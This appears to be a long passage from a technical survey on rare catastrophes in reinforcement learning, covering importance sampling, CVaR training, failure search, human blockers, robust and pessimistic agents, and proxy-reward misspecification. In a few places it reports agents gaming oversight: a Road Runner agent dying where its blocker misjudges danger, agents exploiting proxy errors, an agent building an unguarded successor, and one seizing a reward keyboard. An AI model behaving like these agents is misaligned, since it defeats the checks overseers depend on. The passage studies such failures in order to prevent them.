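
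### Raising the accident rate in a simulator

A designer with a simulator can use importance sampling, which means making accidents happen more often and then correcting for the increase. Davar and colleagues mention it as an alternative, but point out that the designer has to know which changes make bad outcomes more likely, and this may not be obvious in a complicated system.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, worked out a version in which the designer controls only the rate of the rare event. If the event has natural probability ε and the simulator produces it with probability ε̂, each occurrence gets the weight ε/ε̂ and each non-occurrence gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). For route B, a simulator that crashes the robot on half of its trips gives each crash a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary trip a weight of 1.998. The weighted mean is

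0.5 × 0.002 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1.998 × 10 = 9.89

which is the correct value. Frank and colleagues also derive the rate that makes the estimate least noisy. Let T be the rare event's contribution to the value and U the contribution of everything else. The best rate is then

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

For B, T is −0.1 and U is 9.99, so the simulator should crash the robot about once in 100 trips. This cuts the variance from 12.1 to 4.0, so the tester needs only a third as many trips. The gain is much larger if the designer scores each trip by its difference from 10. Ordinary trips then contribute nothing, so the formula gives a crash rate of 100%. T and U aren't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a crash rate of 50% and adjusts it as it learns.

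Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in 1,460 days. In a network without spare links, any failure cut off some traffic, at great cost. Their algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days per link, and its estimate of the network-building policy's value converged quickly. Ordinary learning reached the same estimate, but it needed much longer runs and its estimates swung widely along the way. The shorter runs mattered because each simulated decade took a lot of computation.

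The method requires the designer to know ε. The designer can therefore use simulation to measure how much damage an accident does and how well a policy handles it, but not how often accidents happen. If B's true crash probability is 0.02 and the designer enters 0.001, the estimate stays at 9.89 instead of 7.8, no matter how many trips the computer simulates. The event must also be independent of the agent's current action. The designer can meet this condition for B by treating "on route B" as a state in which a fault can occur.

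Frank and colleagues evaluated fixed policies. *FIRE* (2022) extends the approach to learning a policy for a system that moves computing services between servers and decides where to keep backups. At the natural failure rate, an agent rarely encounters a server failure, so it may learn that backups aren't worth their storage cost. Training with more frequent failures, and with weights that correct for the higher rate, lets Q-learning take failures into account.

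Weighting makes estimates noisy when an accident can happen at any step, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose the simulator raises the failure probability per step from 0.001 to 0.01 in runs of 300 steps. Only about 5% of simulated runs then survive to the end, and each of them has to count as 15 runs. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which deals with rare delays in queues, cites a 2018 result that weighting individual states instead of whole runs can reduce this noise substantially.

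Another way to control the noise is to learn where to increase the probabilities. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) let the altered probabilities depend on the current state and train them with methods much like reinforcement learning. They combine several sets of these probabilities because a system may fail in several unrelated ways, and a single set may concentrate on one of them. On a control task, their estimates of the failure probability were more accurate than those of several other methods.

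### How training on the worst runs can hide good ones

Frequent accidents in training don't help an agent that never learns from the runs in which it avoided them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard methods for maximising CVaR can have this problem, which they call blindness to success. These methods simulate a batch of runs, keep the worst fraction α and discard the rest, including the runs in which the agent tried a good strategy.

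One example is a maze with two paths to a target worth 16 points. Each step subtracts 1 point, for at most 32 steps. The short path passes a zone where, in one run out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path has a worse mean return than the short path but a better CVaR at α = 0.05. During training, the standard method took the long path in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst runs all wandered without reaching the guard or the target, and each returned exactly −32.

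The size of each run's contribution to the update is the difference between its return and the highest return in the worst group. If all the returns in that group are equal, every contribution is zero and the policy stops learning.

Suppose a fraction β of runs share the lowest return, where β is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

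n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of runs in a batch. With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the probability of escaping in a million steps is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the share of runs with the lowest return then varies less from batch to batch.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is a schedule in which training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α, which Chaudhary and colleagues later used with language models. On its own, this schedule led the agent to learn the short path, because the agent was still maximising something close to the mean when it was choosing between the short and long paths. The second part changes the conditions in the simulator so that guards appear more often and charge more. The program learns which conditions lead to low returns and simulates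 those more often, while a fifth of the runs keep the natural conditions in case the dangerous ones change. The agent learned the long path only when the two parts were combined.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow a car that braked hard with probability 0.002 at each of its 20 decisions. At α = 0.01, the combined method had a CVaR cost 28% lower than the alternatives. Its agent kept a larger distance and avoided the rare accidents that happened to an agent maximising the mean. The standard CVaR method did worse than the mean-maximising agent, even when judged by CVaR.

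The combined method needs less prior knowledge than Frank and colleagues' algorithm because it finds which conditions are risky. But the designer still has to choose which conditions the program may vary, and any danger that those conditions don't affect remains as rare as before.

For stability, Greenberg and colleagues keep every weight between 1/5 and 5, which can distort the weights of very rare events. A crash with natural probability 0.001 that makes up half of the simulated trips should have a weight of 0.002, so the lower limit would make it count 100 times as much as it should. This would make the agent more cautious, but it would no longer maximise CVaR at the α that the designer chose.

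### Searching for failures of a finished agent

A designer may also want to test an agent after training, but random testing can take a very large number of runs when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, so seeing a fall with 95% probability required over 300,000 runs, more than its whole training had taken.

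Uesato and colleagues let the tester choose the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial posture or the shape of a race track. To choose well, the tester must predict which conditions are dangerous, but the finished agent fails too rarely to provide examples. They therefore take examples from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often, and train a neural network on them to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x and the stage of training. The tester then draws 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

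The same predictor makes it faster to estimate the failure rate. The tester accepts each random starting condition with a probability proportional to the square root of f(x), then weights the results to correct for this selection. If the predictor were perfect, using the square root would give the least noisy estimate. The table gives the number of runs each method needed, with medians over five agents for the first failure.

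| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Estimating the failure rate here means getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. Finding a single failure takes much less testing, because estimating the rate requires the tester to cover every kind of failure.

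A wrong predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the predictor gives some probability to every condition in which the agent can fail. If it rates a dangerous condition as nearly safe, a test of limited length will usually miss that condition and underestimate the failure rate. To make this less likely for the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues use a predictor that rates unfamiliar conditions as riskier. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

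The approach fails if the finished agent goes wrong in ways that look nothing like its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simpler method, which reran the exact starting conditions in which the agent had failed during training. This method often found failures quickly, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others, so the method found none of its failures.

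They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing couldn't rank them. Using the guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing. The last version wasn't the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training even though average returns usually keep improving. Developers who deploy the latest version may therefore be passing over a safer earlier one.

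### Agents that forget their catastrophes

One reason reliability can fall is that neural networks forget. The Q̂-learning table from earlier keeps the effect of a crash forever. A deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network, learns from a store of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it gradually drop out of the store. The network's estimates then drift until the agent tries the catastrophic action again. According to Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, even a large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the network forgets the penalty along with the catastrophe.

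Their solution is a second network that learns to recognise danger. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last k states before it as dangerous. States from further back go into a separate store of safe states. The second network trains on equal numbers of both, and its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1. The agent then subtracts a penalty from the usual learning target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

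The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. Catastrophes are few, so the program can store every dangerous state. The designer only has to supply a way of recognising a catastrophe after it has happened, as with the error states in Geibel and Wysotzki's method. In 2008, Hans and colleagues proposed a similar method that worked only with tables. They called any return below a cutoff a fatality and combined a function that identifies unsafe states with a backup policy that leads away from them.

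Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers reward only slightly if the best policy rarely comes near danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the agent's average reward per step is at most λε below the best possible. In one experiment λ was 40, so with ε = 0.001 the loss is at most 0.04. With ε above 0.025, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and is uninformative. The penalty is therefore poorly suited to tasks that require constant work close to danger, such as driving in heavy traffic.

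That experiment placed a player on a hill where higher positions earned more reward and the top ended in a cliff. An ordinary DQN learned to stay on the hill but later kept falling off again. With the danger network, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

Results on other tasks were less uniform. Lipton and colleagues first used a small k when training an agent to balance a pole on a cart. In the unsuccessful runs, the network signalled danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. When they set k to 20, the agent did far better than an ordinary DQN. In the video game *Asteroids*, the agent earned more points and lost fewer lives. In *Seaquest*, it earned more points but lost lives about as often as before, possibly because it had found a high-scoring way of playing that also lost lives. A higher return on a task with a danger penalty therefore does not prove that the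 agent had fewer catastrophes.

A designer also cannot read F as a probability. Half of the training examples are dangerous, however rare danger really is, so a state with no evidence either way gets a score of about 0.5. The score is useful for steering the agent, but comparing it with an acceptable risk such as one in a thousand would be a mistake.

### Blocking dangerous actions

The danger network still has to learn from catastrophes that happened. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent even the first catastrophe. A person watches the agent and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect. The agent receives a penalty for the attempt. After a few hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions permanently takes over this role.

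*Trial without Error* tested human oversight on three video games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defences in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level in *Road Runner*. After 4.5 hours of human oversight, there were no catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

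For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them, and those agents never stopped doing so. To find out why, they counted how often an agent with a blocker attempted a catastrophe in *Pong*. It still tried about once in 100 games after mastering the game. The attempts stopped when they switched off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action, which suggests that forgetting was the cause. A blocker prevents these catastrophes because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

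*Road Runner* was harder, because dying at the right moment lets the agent replay the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early blocker stopped the agent from dying in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the blocker. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but never reached zero. When a catastrophe increases the agent's reward, training pushes the agent towards situations the blocker misjudges, so a low error rate on past examples is weak evidence of safety.

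The cost of human attention is the other obstacle. The time required is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In *Pong*, human blocking took 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The agent attempted catastrophes often at first, which kept the number of observations per attempt down to 166. If it had attempted one only in every 100,000 observations, the same training would have taken about 110 days. Like random testing, human blocking takes longer as the catastrophe gets rarer. It also works only if a person can see the danger coming and has time to react.

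### Choosing a method for route B

The designer should first work out how rare the crash on route B must be for B to be acceptable, which depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Acceptable crash probability | Trips without a crash to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean than A | below 0.018 | 164 |
| Higher CVaR than A at α = 0.01 | below 0.00018 | about 16,500 |
| Shortfall probability of at most one in a million | at most 0.000001 | about 3 million |
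| Worst-case return at least as high as A's | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column assumes 95% confidence. Someone who only cares about the mean hardly needs special methods, since 164 ordinary trips are enough.

With a simulator that includes the fault, the designer can make the fault occur on half of the trips. A hundred simulated trips then contain about 50 crashes, enough to establish that a crash returns −100. The designer can reweight the same trips for any assumed crash probability. At a probability of 0.0001, B has both a higher mean and a higher CVaR at α = 0.01 than A. At 0.001 it has only a higher mean, and at 0.02 it has neither. The only remaining unknown is the actual crash probability, which has to come from maintenance records or real trips.

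If nobody knows what triggers the crash, the designer should search for failures first. Suppose the robot crashes only on wet floors, which it meets on one trip in 100, and crashes on one in ten of those trips. Earlier versions of its controller probably slipped more often, so a predictor trained on their runs would identify wet floors as risky. For a 95% chance of seeing a crash, the tester needs only 29 wet trips, instead of 2,995 trips chosen at random.

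Without a simulator, the designer can sometimes do the same thing physically, by wetting the floor and sending the robot through at low speed with someone ready to stop it. If crashes happen only on wet floors, 164 wet trips without a crash would replace the 16,500 ordinary trips in the table. But if crashes can also happen on dry floors, the tester still needs roughly the full number of ordinary trips to rule those out.

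The other methods offer little help here. Extreme value theory extrapolates from smaller losses, and route B has none. Unless the designer records "on route B" as a separate state, a danger network would learn to associate crashes with the junction, which also comes before every safe trip. Even with that separate state, the network would need crashes to learn from. A human supervisor can block B altogether, but can't tell which trip will go wrong if the fault gives no warning.

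If there is no simulator and nobody can identify or recreate the conditions behind the crash, the designer can test only on ordinary trips. A designer who cares mainly about the mean and can accept losing a robot should try B. If the true probability of a crash is 0.001 per trip, there is about a 15% chance of at least one crash during the 164 test trips. For anyone who set the cutoff at 0 because a crash is unacceptable, A is the sensible choice, though it gives up an average return of 1.89 per trip.

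## When the model or the reward is wrong

Tests can narrow down route B's crash probability, but a designer often has to choose a policy before the tests finish. The rewards may also be wrong, in which case even exact probabilities can lead to the wrong choice. A well-chosen cutoff and a correct update rule don't fix errors in the probabilities or the rewards.

### Planning for the worst model

Suppose the designer knows only that B's crash probability, p, lies between 0.001 and 0.01. B's mean return is 10 − 110p, so it lies between 8.9 and 9.89, and a cautious designer would assume 8.9.

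A robust Markov decision process extends this reasoning to problems with many steps. The designer specifies a set of possible models, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest mean return under the least favourable model in the set. The robust Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum is over the transition probabilities that the set allows for action a in state s. If the set contains a single model, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. If it allows every distribution over the possible next states, the minimum puts all the probability on the worst one, as in Heger's criterion.

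The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which can make it too pessimistic. Even if a designer knows that either the brakes or the steering is faulty, but not both, the agent plans for both faults.

At the junction, the robust mean of B is 8.9, so the agent still prefers B to A. It would switch to A only if the set included crash probabilities above 0.018.

| | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Shortfall probability |
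|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Route B, p = 0.001 | 9.89 | −1 | 0.001 |
| Route B, p = 0.01 | 8.90 | −100 | 0.01 |

A robust mean protects the designer from overestimating B's average, but it gives a crash no more weight than any other loss of the same size. A designer who is unsure of the model and also wants to avoid catastrophe has to apply a risk criterion under the worst model. For example, if the permitted probability of a shortfall is 0.005, B is acceptable at p = 0.001 but not at p = 0.01.

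In *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises reward while keeping its safety cost below a threshold, even if an attacker distorts its observations. But this threshold still applies to an average over runs.

CVaR at α = 0.01 counts B's crash as if its probability were 0.1, so it equals a robust mean over crash probabilities up to 0.1. A designer could use this set of probabilities to make the agent take A, but the set would then express an aversion to crashes rather than the designer's beliefs about how likely a crash is.

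### Robust Q-learning

Solving the robust equation directly requires a nominal model, which is a best estimate of the transition probabilities. The designer builds the uncertainty set around this estimate. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025, revised October 2026) shows how an agent can learn the robust values without estimating the nominal model.

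The set contains every distribution within a total variation distance σ of the training environment's probabilities. This distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst distribution in the set moves a probability of σ from the next states with the highest values to the state with the lowest value.

The algorithm reproduces this shift by altering the agent's experience. For each state and action, it looks for a dividing value τ such that next states worth more than τ have a total probability below σ, while those worth τ or more have at least σ. After each step, it compares the next state's value with τ:

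- If the value is below τ, the agent keeps the state it observed.
- If the value is above τ, the agent replaces the state with the lowest-valued one.
- If the value equals τ, the agent replaces the state just often enough to bring the total replaced probability to σ.

It then makes an ordinary Q-learning update with the resulting state. Suppose B crashes with probability 0.001 in training and σ is 0.009. The agent then treats about one in 111 successful trips as a crash. These and the real crashes give a total crash probability of 0.01, and B's entry settles at 8.9.

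The agent doesn't know τ in advance, so it finds τ by repeatedly halving an interval and counting how many next states have values above the midpoint. Those values have to stay fixed during the count, so training runs in stages. In each stage, the agent uses the dividing values from the previous stage while estimating those for the next. It stores only a few numbers for each state-action pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores tens of thousands of numbers, whereas a full transition model would need 10 million.

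Jiao and Li prove that, with high probability, every entry ends up within ε of its robust value after roughly

1/(μ ε² (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, σ)) + t/(μ(1 − γ))

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair, and t is roughly how long the agent takes to forget where it started. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1, μ = 0.001 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 40 billion steps. The corresponding figure for ordinary Q-learning is 400 billion. The robust problem needs less data because every state carries the same risk of a move to the worst state, which narrows the differences between their values.

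That shared risk is a drawback at the junction because the set lets any action lead to the worst state, which adds imaginary crashes to route A too. With σ = 0.009, the robust values are 7.03 for A, 8.90 for B and 8.97 for C. A's value falls almost as much as the others', and the agent prefers C to A for every σ below 0.98. A designer who knows that A can't crash would need a smaller σ for A, but Jiao and Li use the same σ everywhere.

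### Catastrophes the agent has never seen

A total variation set can include a transition that has never occurred. If the robot has crashed on B, the set allows a crash on A as well. Some other common sets can't include such a transition. For example, some sets limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, from the nominal model. They give no probability to a next state that the nominal model rules out.

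The catastrophic state must be on the agent's list of states, because otherwise no σ gives it any probability. If it is on the list but the agent never reaches it, μ is 0 and the guarantee no longer applies. In practice, the state would keep its starting value of 0, the lowest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the algorithm would treat it as the worst state whether or not it was dangerous.

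*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes a similar objection to earlier work on robust decision processes. That work assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere, and an agent can get that knowledge only by observing every failure it is supposed to avoid.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a very large collection of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. It gives each model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches at least β. It then scores each policy by its lowest mean return under any of these models and picks the policy with the highest score.

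Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designer trusts. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It gives the mentor control for that step if the mentor's predicted return exceeds the agent's pessimistic return by more than a random margin, or if every option has a pessimistic value of 0.

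Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to 0. They also prove a safety result. Take any event that has never happened, where an event is a condition that a program can check from the history and the latest action. The probability that the agent never causes it before the mentor does is at least

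1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model. The factor c compares w with the prior probability of a twin model that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

The proof relies on this twin, which fits every observation as well as the true model does until the event occurs, so it keeps its share of the agent's belief. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. For example, if the mentor always takes route A, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably never take route B. Unlike Q̂-learning, it doesn't need a crash to learn to avoid B, and nobody has to tell it that B is dangerous.

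The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, for any value of β.

The assumptions are demanding. The true environment has to be in the collection of models, the mentor's policy has to be among those the agent considers, and every actual reward has to exceed some positive minimum. The computation is also intractable except for very simple collections of models. The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. If cw is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Training under the mentor's control first can raise w but doesn't change c.

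Cohen admits in a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that it is unclear whether a highly pessimistic agent would be useful. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the extreme case, in which the agent can't act because there is a plausible account of how every action ends badly. More training data can rule out some of those accounts.

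Another weakness is that the theorem no longer ensures that the robot avoids route B after the mentor has taken it a single time, because taking B is then no longer unprecedented. But one uneventful trip is almost no evidence about a crash that happens once in 1,000 trips.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) partly fixes this with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that already gets good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new, and could lose a lot. The agent maximises its ordinary expected return, averaged over all its models, and a mentor takes over whenever the best predicted value, measured as an average reward per step, is −1 or less. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

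Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the agent's own policy causes an event for the nth time, then

n (log₂(n + 1))² > L/2^(K + C)

where K is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent can. To make the robot wait for 2,995 mentor trips on B, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing a crash, the right-hand side would have to be about 400,000. L also doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, and so does the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety.

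The mentors also take over at random to show the agent good strategies. The share of time they spend in control slowly shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule in the proof, they are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one is purely theoretical, because no computer can run it exactly. It also avoids good events that its mentors have never brought about. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

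### When a safe score hides a catastrophe

So far, the agent's reward has matched how good each outcome is. In practice, the agent usually optimises a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward that the designer cares about. A cutoff on the proxy return doesn't limit how low the true return can fall. Suppose route A shakes the robot so badly that it ruins every parcel, but the reward counts only deliveries. The proxy return is 8 on every trip, so A has a shortfall probability of 0 and a worst-case return of 8, even if the true return is −60 and every trip is a catastrophe.

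A margin helps if the designer knows how far the proxy can overstate the true return. For any margin d,

Pr(true return < c) ≤ Pr(proxy return < c + d) + Pr(proxy return − true return > d)

because a true return below c requires either a low proxy return or an overstatement of more than d. If the proxy never overstates the true return by more than d, training for a proxy return of at least c + d is enough. Otherwise, the designer has to estimate the last term, which depends on the policy. A designer may find that the proxy is accurate on 999 of 1,000 runs of an early policy, but further training favours policies that score well, including those that score well only because of errors in the proxy. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the results can be very bad even if the reward is wrong only rarely.

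### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a proxy has to reveal about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an outcome is typically a whole history of observations, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If its expected true reward is at least the safety threshold V†, the proxy must contain at least

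d/p

bits of information about the true reward.

The number p describes how easily an agent can bring about a particular outcome. For each outcome, take the highest probability that any policy can give it, and average this over the environments that the designer considers possible. The largest of these averages is p. The numerator is

d = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))

where b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the corresponding true reward. The primordial value is the true performance of a capable agent with an essentially arbitrary goal. With the earlier figures of 0.05 and 0.1, b is 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 then gives d = 0.74 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 740 million bits. A person who chooses between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 740 million choices.

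The division by p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In a simplified version of the problem, each outcome belongs to one of L groups, and the agent turns out to be able to reach only one group. It picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome highest in most of the groups, and the information it needs grows in proportion to L.

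The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes have the same distribution and are independent, so learning that one accident is bad reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the environment makes attainable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, and a second theorem partly relaxes it. The designer can group outcomes with the same true reward, and p then refers to the easiest group to reach. Marklund and colleagues expect p to remain tiny, but their argument assumes a deterministic world in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. This assumption fails for broad groups. An agent can almost always act without injuring anyone, even though any particular injury-free history is almost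 always out of reach. If all such histories were equally good, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to less than one bit in the example. A low bound doesn't show that the proxy is safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

Their example of a coding agent also seems to overstate the information required, because d depends on how hard it is to single out *some* safe outcome, which can take far fewer bits than describing one completely. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes, and that the designer needs to specify millions or billions of them. Suppose instead that an agent with an arbitrary goal reaches an outcome worth 1 with probability one in a million, and otherwise gets 0. Then b is about 0.0005, and d is only 4.5 bits for a threshold of 0.5. Most of the required information has to come from a small p, which is the quantity that generalisation could change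 most.

### Proxies that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* instead examines whether a proxy can pass a test of accuracy and still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues assume that training guarantees some degree of agreement between the agent's values and people's values, and that the agent then optimises its own values with unlimited power.

In the paper's continuous model, a state of the world is a point in a bounded space. People choose a distribution for sampling states, and the agent's value function, a proxy for theirs, passes a test if the probability of sampling a state where the two differ by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes, provided the distribution doesn't concentrate probability on single points. Roughly, the proof adds a spike to the human value function at the state people like least. The spike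 is narrow enough to pass the test, but a sufficiently powerful agent will seek out that state.

If there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier railway example, the agent's only error was the value it gave to the collision.

A proxy reward can be bad even if it includes everything people care about. Suppose a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but its reward trades them off differently than its owner would. It may serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction. A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. A proxy that values all the right attributes can lead to a state worth η or less to people exactly when some efficient state is worth that little to them.

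Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training produces them. They describe their spiked proxy as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training produces. Marklund and colleagues average over what the designer doesn't know, but their result depends on the independence assumption. Neither paper therefore gives a probability that a trained system will be catastrophic.

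### Limiting optimisation

Both papers assume that the agent optimises the proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also study an agent that chooses its probabilities over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting distribution)

The starting distribution is uniform over the best policies that someone could choose without information. The agent multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ sets the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. One of the optimisers in Cross and colleagues' paper reweights states by the same formula.

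Suppose the starting policy leads to an outcome worth 0.9 half the time and to one worth 0.3 almost all the rest of the time. The proxy reward matches the true reward for both. One time in a million, the policy leads to an outcome with a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1.

| λ | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.904 | 0.862 |
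| 150 | 0.987 | 0.119 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Optimisation helps when moderate but becomes disastrous when strong. A designer who saw only the proxy reward would see steady improvement throughout. At λ = 200, a cutoff of 0.5 on the proxy reward would classify almost no runs as catastrophes, although nearly all of them would be.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive limit on the information in the proxy, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ make the agent perform better than the best uninformed policy. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that λ or a minimum size for the improvement.

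Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the fraction q of a starting policy's actions that the proxy ranks highest, so it makes any bad action at most 1/q times as likely as the starting policy does. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would reach the bad outcome about once in 100,000 runs and otherwise get 0.9. A designer who knows how often the starting policy causes a catastrophe can therefore limit how often the quantilizer does, even without knowing which actions the proxy overrates.

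Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a language model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues show that this can fail if the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's actions. Such a predictor is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it assigns some probability to actions that the person would never take. If it assigns a harmful action a probability of 0.001, taking that action with certainty adds only about 10 bits of KL divergence, however harmful the action is. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem matters in practice, although current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

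### The worst case over possible rewards

A designer who is unsure about the true reward can write down several candidate reward functions, find each policy's lowest mean return across them, and choose the policy for which that figure is highest. Suppose an accident on B or C might injure a person, so the designer adds a second reward function that scores either accident at −5,000.

| Route | Mean, original rewards | Mean, accidents score −5,000 | Lower of the two |
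|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9.89 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| C | 9.96 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The robot now takes A, which it wouldn't do if it maximised a robust mean over crash probabilities up to 0.01. Coste and colleagues, whose work Ebtekar and Cohen mention, apply the same principle to learned rewards by maximising the lowest score from several reward models. An agent then gains nothing by exploiting an error in one model if another gives the result a low score.

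The candidate rewards have to share a scale. Subtracting 20 from every score under one reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, but may make its score the lowest for every policy, so the agent ignores the other rewards. One remedy is to score each policy by its improvement over a policy the designer trusts, because any added constant then cancels out.

Pessimism over world models can serve the same purpose, because each of Cohen and Hutter's models predicts rewards as well as observations. They describe an agent that is unsure whether its reward reflects how satisfied its operators are or just the number someone types on a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would expect a low reward for doing so, because it wouldn't satisfy the operators. This argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim that it settles the matter.

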